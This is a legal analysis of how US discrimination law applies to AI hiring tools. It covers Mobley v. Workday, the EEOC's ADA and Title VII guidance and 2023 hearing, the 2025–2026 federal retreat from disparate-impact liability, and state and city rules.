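In September, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had asked the court to certify a class action. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and Workday says they would "sweep in millions of applicants", according to Bot Mutiny. In its November reply, Workday described itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions at issue. It argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject,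 so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. If Lin agrees, the agent theory would remain valid law but become very expensive to use, because each applicant would have to prove separately what an employer had delegated for a particular vacancy.

Workday also compared the plaintiffs' accounts of different employers. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that a quick rejection must have come from the AI. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether the AI discriminates, because people who join such a lawsuit are mostly people who were turned down or ignored. A useful test would compare the pass rates of different groups at employers that used the features. Lin will consider the class request at the same March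 2027 hearing as Workday's motion to break up the age group.

Even if vendors can be liable, someone has to decide how they share the cost with employers. At the 2023 hearing, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, described civil rights standards he had helped write. They would usually make the vendor and employer jointly liable, so an applicant could recover the full amount from either. When a vendor sells to a small employer, the vendor alone would pay. He argued that the party best placed to prevent the discrimination should have the strongest incentive to do so. The standards were a proposal for new rules, and Samuels did not comment on them.

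### Three ways to breach the ADA

A vendor's general test results are least useful for judging disability discrimination, because the ADA protects people differently from Title VII. The EEOC's 2022 document describes three common ways an employer's tool can violate the ADA. Like the 2023 document, it is technical assistance and not a statement by Samuels, but the duties it explains come from the statute.

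The first is failing to provide a reasonable accommodation that an applicant needs for the tool to rate them fairly. Someone with limited use of their hands may know the answers to a timed test but be unable to type them fast enough. The employer has to offer another format, such as spoken answers, or consider a different test of the same knowledge, unless this would cause significant difficulty or expense. To request an accommodation, the applicant only has to tell the employer that a medical condition may affect the result. They do not have to mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation". The employer can ask for medical evidence if the disability is not obvious.

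A second way an employer can violate the ADA is by screening out a person who could do the job, with an accommodation if the law requires one. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment will reject a person who stopped working for medical treatment. Video software that infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns is likely to misjudge an applicant with a speech impediment. The employer can still defend a criterion that is job related and consistent with business necessity, but only if no reasonable accommodation would let the applicant meet it.

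The third is an unlawful medical inquiry. Before making a job offer, an employer generally may not ask questions likely to reveal a disability or give a medical examination, whether or not it uses software to do so. A tool can violate this rule without rejecting anybody, because the inquiry itself is unlawful. Personality tests come closest to violating it. Mobley alleges that the assessments he had to take were likely to reveal mental health disorders, and that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them.

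### Why group averages do not settle an individual's claim

A disparate-impact case under Title VII begins with the pass rates of groups. But the ADA forbids criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities," so a claim under it needs only one person who was screened out.

Suppose an employer tests applicants' memory with video games, and 100 of 200 applicants without disabilities pass, as do 20 of 40 with disabilities. Both groups pass at a rate of 50%, so no test of disparate impact would show a problem. But one of the 20 applicants with disabilities who failed is blind and could not see the games. She may have an excellent memory, and the fact that applicants with asthma or diabetes passed doesn't show whether the test measured hers.

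Validation does not answer her claim either. The 2022 document uses a similar example to explain that a test can measure memory accurately for most people and still be inaccurate for particular applicants who are blind. A vendor could therefore meet every statistical standard in the Uniform Guidelines, and its customers could still be liable under the ADA. Few employers could calculate these rates anyway, since they generally can't ask applicants about disability before an offer.

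An individual applicant can prove an ADA claim without statistics, but the need for individual proof may make a class of such claims harder to certify. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software flags applicants by indirect signs of disability, including gaps in their work history. The claim is close to the EEOC's chatbot example. Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at protected traits. That does not really answer the allegation, because a protected trait can cause a gap in employment. Still, whether a disability caused the gap, and whether the person could do the job, will differ from one applicant to the next.

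### A timed test for compliance officers

Gary Friedman, a lawyer who represents employers, gave an example from one of his clients when answering Charlotte Burrows, then the chair, at the 2023 hearing. The client fills certain compliance jobs with the help of a 45-minute online test of research and writing, which an algorithm scores. Friedman saw a real benefit in this, because the client cared less about doctorates and prestigious universities than about how well people did the work. But an applicant with generalised anxiety disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) might do badly on a timed test and still do the job just as well.

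If the applicant tells the employer beforehand that a medical condition will make the time limit a problem, that counts as a request for accommodation. The 2022 document lists extra time as an accommodation. The employer does not have to lower the pass mark, because the Act never requires lower performance standards.

If she says nothing, takes the test and fails, she may still have a claim that it screened her out. That claim depends largely on whether speed matters in the job. An employer whose compliance staff have to answer urgent questions within the hour has a reasonable case for a time limit. If the staff normally have days to write a report, the limit mostly measures something the job does not require. Showing that applicants with disabilities pass as often as others would not help the employer, because many disabilities do not affect how a person copes with a deadline.

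Before a job offer, the law restricts what employers can ask about disabilities, but applicants can ask for an accommodation at any stage. The 2022 document explained how. When Friedman testified eight months later, he thought applicants were traditionally not supposed to raise a disability before an offer, and he asked the EEOC for guidance on accommodating them. If an experienced employment lawyer was unsure about this, many applicants surely are too.

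### Notice, records and human review

The duty to accommodate applies to limitations the employer knows about, so the applicant usually has to raise the limitation first. As Jackson Lewis reported it, the notice item on Samuels's checklist is there because people with disabilities need to know what kind of tool the employer is using before they can ask for an appropriate accommodation. The applicant for the compliance job can't ask for more time in advance if she learns of the time limit only when the clock starts.

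Samuels recommended giving notice to everyone, but the ADA does not require it. The 2022 document permits employers to describe the steps of an evaluation and invite requests for accommodation, and calls this a "promising practice". If an employer gives no notice, a rejected applicant may still claim that the tool screened her out.

Commissioner Andrea Lucas doubted that disclosure would achieve much. She asked Klein what kind of notice an ordinary person could understand, or even a fairly sophisticated one who is not a computer scientist, and worried about creating a mere paper requirement. Klein called this "a serious concern." He had just told another commissioner that people never come to his firm saying an algorithm discriminated against them, because they cannot observe it. He told Lucas that unions and civil rights organisations have the expertise to interpret what applicants report.

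Her doubt seems right about explanations of how a model reaches its scores, but it applies less to the notice that accommodation requires. A notice such as "You will have 45 minutes, you will need to type, and software will score your answers" is easy to understand and tells most people whether they need to ask for an accommodation. Giving useful notice is harder when a CV screener penalises gaps. Telling applicants that software will read their CVs gives them no reason to explain a year of medical treatment, so the notice would have to name the criterion, which the employer may not know.

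Samuels asked Scherer, whose standards call for employers to keep more records, what the law already requires and what he would add. He said employers must document the outcomes of their selection processes in some detail, but generally do not have to record how they chose a tool, how it operates or what they told candidates about accommodation. One reason is that the Uniform Guidelines are older than the ADA. He wanted employers to keep the exact wording of notices, requests for accommodation and the explanations they gave for refusing them.

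An EEOC regulation already requires employers to keep accommodation requests for a year. But it covers only documents that exist, and a request typed into a vendor's chat window might never reach the employer's files. The record-keeping item in Samuels's checklist was about monitoring a tool's training, which the ADA does not explicitly require.

She then asked Scherer how human review, another of his standards, could be offered to people who ask for it without losing the efficiency employers bought the tools for. "Sadly, I don't think it can," he replied, adding that assessing each candidate individually meant losing some efficiency. He suggested a quicker version in which the reviewer sees the system's recommendation and the factors behind it, instead of starting again from the full application. The candidate could then point out, for example, that the software had missed relevant experience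 because it was described in an unusual way.

Scherer argued that Title VII and the ADA already require individual assessment. This is doubtful for Title VII because employers have long rejected people on a test score alone, and the statute expressly allows professionally developed ability tests that are not designed or used to discriminate. His argument is stronger for the ADA, since a human assessment could be a reasonable accommodation for an applicant the software cannot rate accurately, though only that applicant would be entitled to it. Samuels asked about human review but never said the law requires it, and it is not among the six items on her checklist.

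Human review could also affect whether the vendor is liable. Workday's main defence is that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject. That defence becomes more plausible the more carefully an employer's staff review the software's recommendations, but the employer is responsible for the result either way.

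## Whether new rules are needed, and what changed after 2025

Samuels argued that existing law covers hiring software, but she seems to have made no public statement for or against new legislation. At the 2023 hearing, which she called "just a down payment on this continuing discussion," she wanted study and advice from witnesses, which the EEOC could turn into guidance without any new powers. She came closest to addressing whether existing law polices these tools well enough when she asked Matthew Scherer what records it already required and what he would add.

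Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the commission at the time, was more forthcoming. In MeriTalk's *EEOC Tackling AI Tech as Part of Core Mission*, she rejected the idea that hiring software sits in a "law-free zone," but also said that new authorities "might be needed and certainly welcome." Someone can therefore agree with Samuels that existing laws cover these tools and still want Congress to act.

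### Proposals at the 2023 hearing

Keith Sonderling had been asking the EEOC to say something about AI since at least 2021. He said in Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Bias Needs EEOC Oversight, Official Says* (2021) that it was unfair for employers to face lawsuits over these tools when the responsible agency "has said nothing." A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI tools in February 2020, but no legislation followed, according to Bloomberg Government. The EEOC cannot write substantive rules under Title VII, and several of the proposals it heard from witnesses in January 2023 required more authority than it had.

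Pauline Kim proposed the smallest change, which was for the EEOC to clarify doctrine that courts had developed for human decision makers. It could state, for instance, that a correlation alone does not validate a hiring tool. Employers would then have guidance before a court ruled on the question, without waiting for Congress. But courts need not defer to the EEOC's reading of Title VII, and a later commission can reverse the guidance.

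Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a law professor at the University of North Carolina, made the most far-reaching proposals. One was a new kind of claim, "discrimination per se." An applicant would point to a practice with an obvious potential to exclude a protected group, such as using a variable that stands in for race, and the employer would then have to show that the practice does not discriminate. She also proposed mandatory outside audits. Her proposals address a real problem, since the employer or vendor has the pass rates needed to prove a disparity and applicants rarely do.

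But Title VII has required the complaining party to demonstrate the disparity since 1991, so only Congress could shift that burden. Most facts on a CV also correlate with some protected characteristic. Unless Congress defined "per se" narrowly, employers might have to defend nearly every criterion they use.

Audits would be less disruptive, but a general requirement to conduct them would probably also need legislation. SHRM's *EEOC Solicits Recommendations to Curb AI-Driven Discrimination* reported that other panellists also wanted the EEOC to make employers audit and document their systems and tell applicants about them. Of these, the EEOC could most plausibly have required documentation on its own, because Title VII lets it set rules, by regulation and after a public hearing, on what records employers keep.

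Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce preferred voluntary standards and opposed audit mandates for now. A good argument for waiting is that an audit is only as useful as the test the auditor applies. With a large pool of applicants, an auditor who used the four-fifths rule could clear a tool that one who used statistical significance would flag. A mandate that didn't specify the test would let vendors choose the easier one. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian told the same hearing that vendors avoid testing because they fear someone will demand the results. A voluntary standard would not address that fear, so the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to adopt it.

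Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wanted the EEOC to build up its capacity to oversee algorithmic hiring tools and to learn from the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies most hiring software as high-risk and places duties on developers before they sell a product, whereas American discrimination law is mostly enforced after a rejected applicant complains. That is a serious gap if, as Adam Klein testified, applicants never come to his firm saying an algorithm discriminated against them. But the EEOC's capacity depends on who runs it. By October 2025, staff able to analyze a hiring model would have had few disparate-impact cases to work on.

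Sonderling objected on procedural grounds at the EEOC hearing. The agency had issued its 2022 document on disability and software without public comment, and he wanted a "robust public comment period" for anything further on AI. He said the commission was about to hear accusations against vendors "with no rebuttal," and that the vendors he had met took discrimination seriously and were willing to explain their designs. Andrea Lucas agreed that vendors should have been at the hearing.

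The complaint was fair, because Samuels had just asked how vendors and employers could design systems that don't discriminate, and a vendor could have told her what its customers ask for. The EEOC published its Title VII document that May without a comment period. The usual defense of skipping one is that it takes months and that companies have an obvious interest in a lenient reading of the law.

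### How easily guidance disappears

An EEOC chair can issue technical assistance without a vote, and a later chair can remove it without a vote or rulemaking. The EEOC's AI documents were removed from its website this way in early 2025. The National Law Review found that the Title VII document, the tips for workers and the page on the AI initiative were gone, leaving "a landing page with broken links and a YouTube video."

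The agency's harassment guidance lasted longer because the commissioners had voted for it. The dismissal of Samuels and Burrows left the EEOC without a quorum for much of 2025, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel. The commission therefore could not vote to withdraw that guidance until January 2026. A new majority can rescind guidance that an earlier one approved, and on 28 October 2026 the EEOC announced that the commissioners had rescinded their 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

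The Uniform Guidelines are harder to remove. Four federal agencies adopted them together and they are in the Code of Federal Regulations, so the EEOC is formally proposing to rescind them. If the agency had accepted Sonderling's demand for public comment and written its views on software into the Guidelines, those views would probably still be in place, though they would not have bound a court.

Deleting the documents did not remove any legal duties, because the documents had not created any. But employers lost a plain explanation of how to test a tool, and applicants lost a government document that supported their reading of the statute.

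### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* quotes the order's stated purpose, which is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The order gave the attorney general and the EEOC's chair 45 days to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on a disparate-impact theory, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate Impact Liability*. In May 2025, HR Dive reported that a group of former EEOC and Labor Department officials had responded that an executive order "cannot overrule" existing law.

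On 15 September 2025, an EEOC memo told staff to close disparate-impact charges by the end of the month and send the workers right-to-sue letters, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* notes that the policy covers charges based solely on disparate impact. An applicant generally needs a right-to-sue letter before suing under Title VII, but loses the EEOC's investigation when the charge is closed. The EEOC can demand an employer's records at no cost to the person who complained, while a private plaintiff must first file a lawsuit that survives a motion to dismiss to get them.

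In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The office replied on 9 June, "They are not." In July the Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job related.

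Other parts of the government have been slower. On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of record keeping under the Guidelines until June 2029, so employers must still keep the applicant records needed to measure a disparity (DirectEmployers, 2026). In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they don't show a tool's pass rates, but a lopsided workforce can be the first sign of a problem in hiring.

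The EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The proposal seems not to have advanced further by early December, so the Guidelines remain in force.

### The administration's case

The administration's argument rests on the principle that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) uses New Haven's firefighter promotion exam as its central example. The city could keep the exam results and risk a disparate-impact suit, or throw them out and deny people promotion because of race. The office argues that employers everywhere face the same pressure, because nearly every job qualification affects some group disproportionately. It also argues that since the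 government may not discriminate by race, it may not push private employers to do so. The office concludes that disparate impact, under the EEOC's approach, works as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate."

The opinion leaves disparate impact in Title VII but treats it as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination and narrows it accordingly. An employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative with less impact. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) adds that the office considers the Guidelines' validation requirement "atextual and onerous."

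Under this reading, the employer would probably win the case over the CV tool that passes 30% of women and 50% of men. A correlation between the scores and how long people stay in the job might be enough to justify the tool, even if the model found it by marking down women of childbearing age, as in Kim's example. The applicant could still offer the second model, but the employer would say that it is not equally effective because it is half a percentage point less accurate. Looking for hidden intent also works poorly for software, because a model can produce a large disparity that nobody at the employer or the vendor wanted.

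Employers do face real pressure, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. The office also has good reason to ask for proof of causation, which the statute requires. It is much less convincing on business necessity, because the statute says "necessity," a much stricter standard than "convenient." The National Women's Law Center (2026), in a reply to the opinion, points out that Congress deliberately returned the burden of persuasion on this point to employers in 1991, after a 1989 decision had shifted it to workers. And if a disparity counts only when it suggests intent, the disparate-impact clause adds little to Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination.

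The opinion's treatment of alternative practices is also awkward. Under the opinion, even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, yet an applicant is expected to propose a practice that matters legally because it produces less disparity. An employer that adopted a model because it produced less disparity, as Samuels suggests in the "multiple models" item on her checklist, could not be sure the Justice Department would approve.

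### What survives

The statutes have not changed. The opinion binds the EEOC, but Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as "neither a judicial finding nor a legislative change." Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and *Mobley v. Workday* is continuing without the agency's help. Samuels's group, EEO Leaders, called the opinion "legally flawed," according to Husch Blackwell.

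Private lawyers are unlikely to replace the EEOC. Seyfarth notes that they have tended to avoid large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of finding the applicants who lost out. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because anyone challenging AI "probably" has to use disparate impact, as Brad Kelley, formerly Sonderling's chief counsel, said in Law360's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias*.

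Claims of intentional discrimination are unaffected, so the EEOC could still bring a case like the one against iTutorGroup. Applicants with disabilities can still demand reasonable accommodation under the ADA, because the June opinion concerns only Title VII.

A later administration may also resume federal enforcement, so Creel and Rynarzewska suggest that employers' liability is "possibly being temporally deferred, not negated." That is true for a tool that stays in use, but someone rejected in 2026 has at most 300 days to file a Title VII charge, and a new EEOC could do little for people who missed the deadline.

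The current statement closest to Samuels's position comes from Burrows. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the 1964 Act holds every screening device to the same standard, which is that it must measure what the job requires. Burrows's example is a case the EEOC settled in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Under the Justice Department's reading, the company might have won by calling the test a plausible check on drivers.

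Burrows describes traditional civil rights law as one of the few tools available "until Congress enacts new laws," and concedes that disparate impact is "not a complete answer" to badly designed AI. Samuels has not gone that far in her public statements about AI. Burrows's position is more modest than the claim that existing law is sufficient, and easier to defend.

### State and city rules

Since July 2023 New York City has required an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, the nearest American test of Ajunwa's proposal. Kelley and Rogers's *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025) repeats critics' verdict that the law is "a toothless flop," and notes that the city's enforcement agency cannot open investigations on its own initiative and had reported no complaints as of 2024. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory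 effect and required them to tell applicants when they use AI. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and make employers keep the data for four years. A federal court enjoined enforcement of Colorado's broader AI Act on 27 April 2026, before it took effect, in a case brought by the AI company xAI, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. DCI Consulting counts four states that have recently strengthened disparate-impact law in general. Those laws may withstand legal challenges better than Colorado's, because the executive order Trump signed in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI targets laws written specifically for AI.
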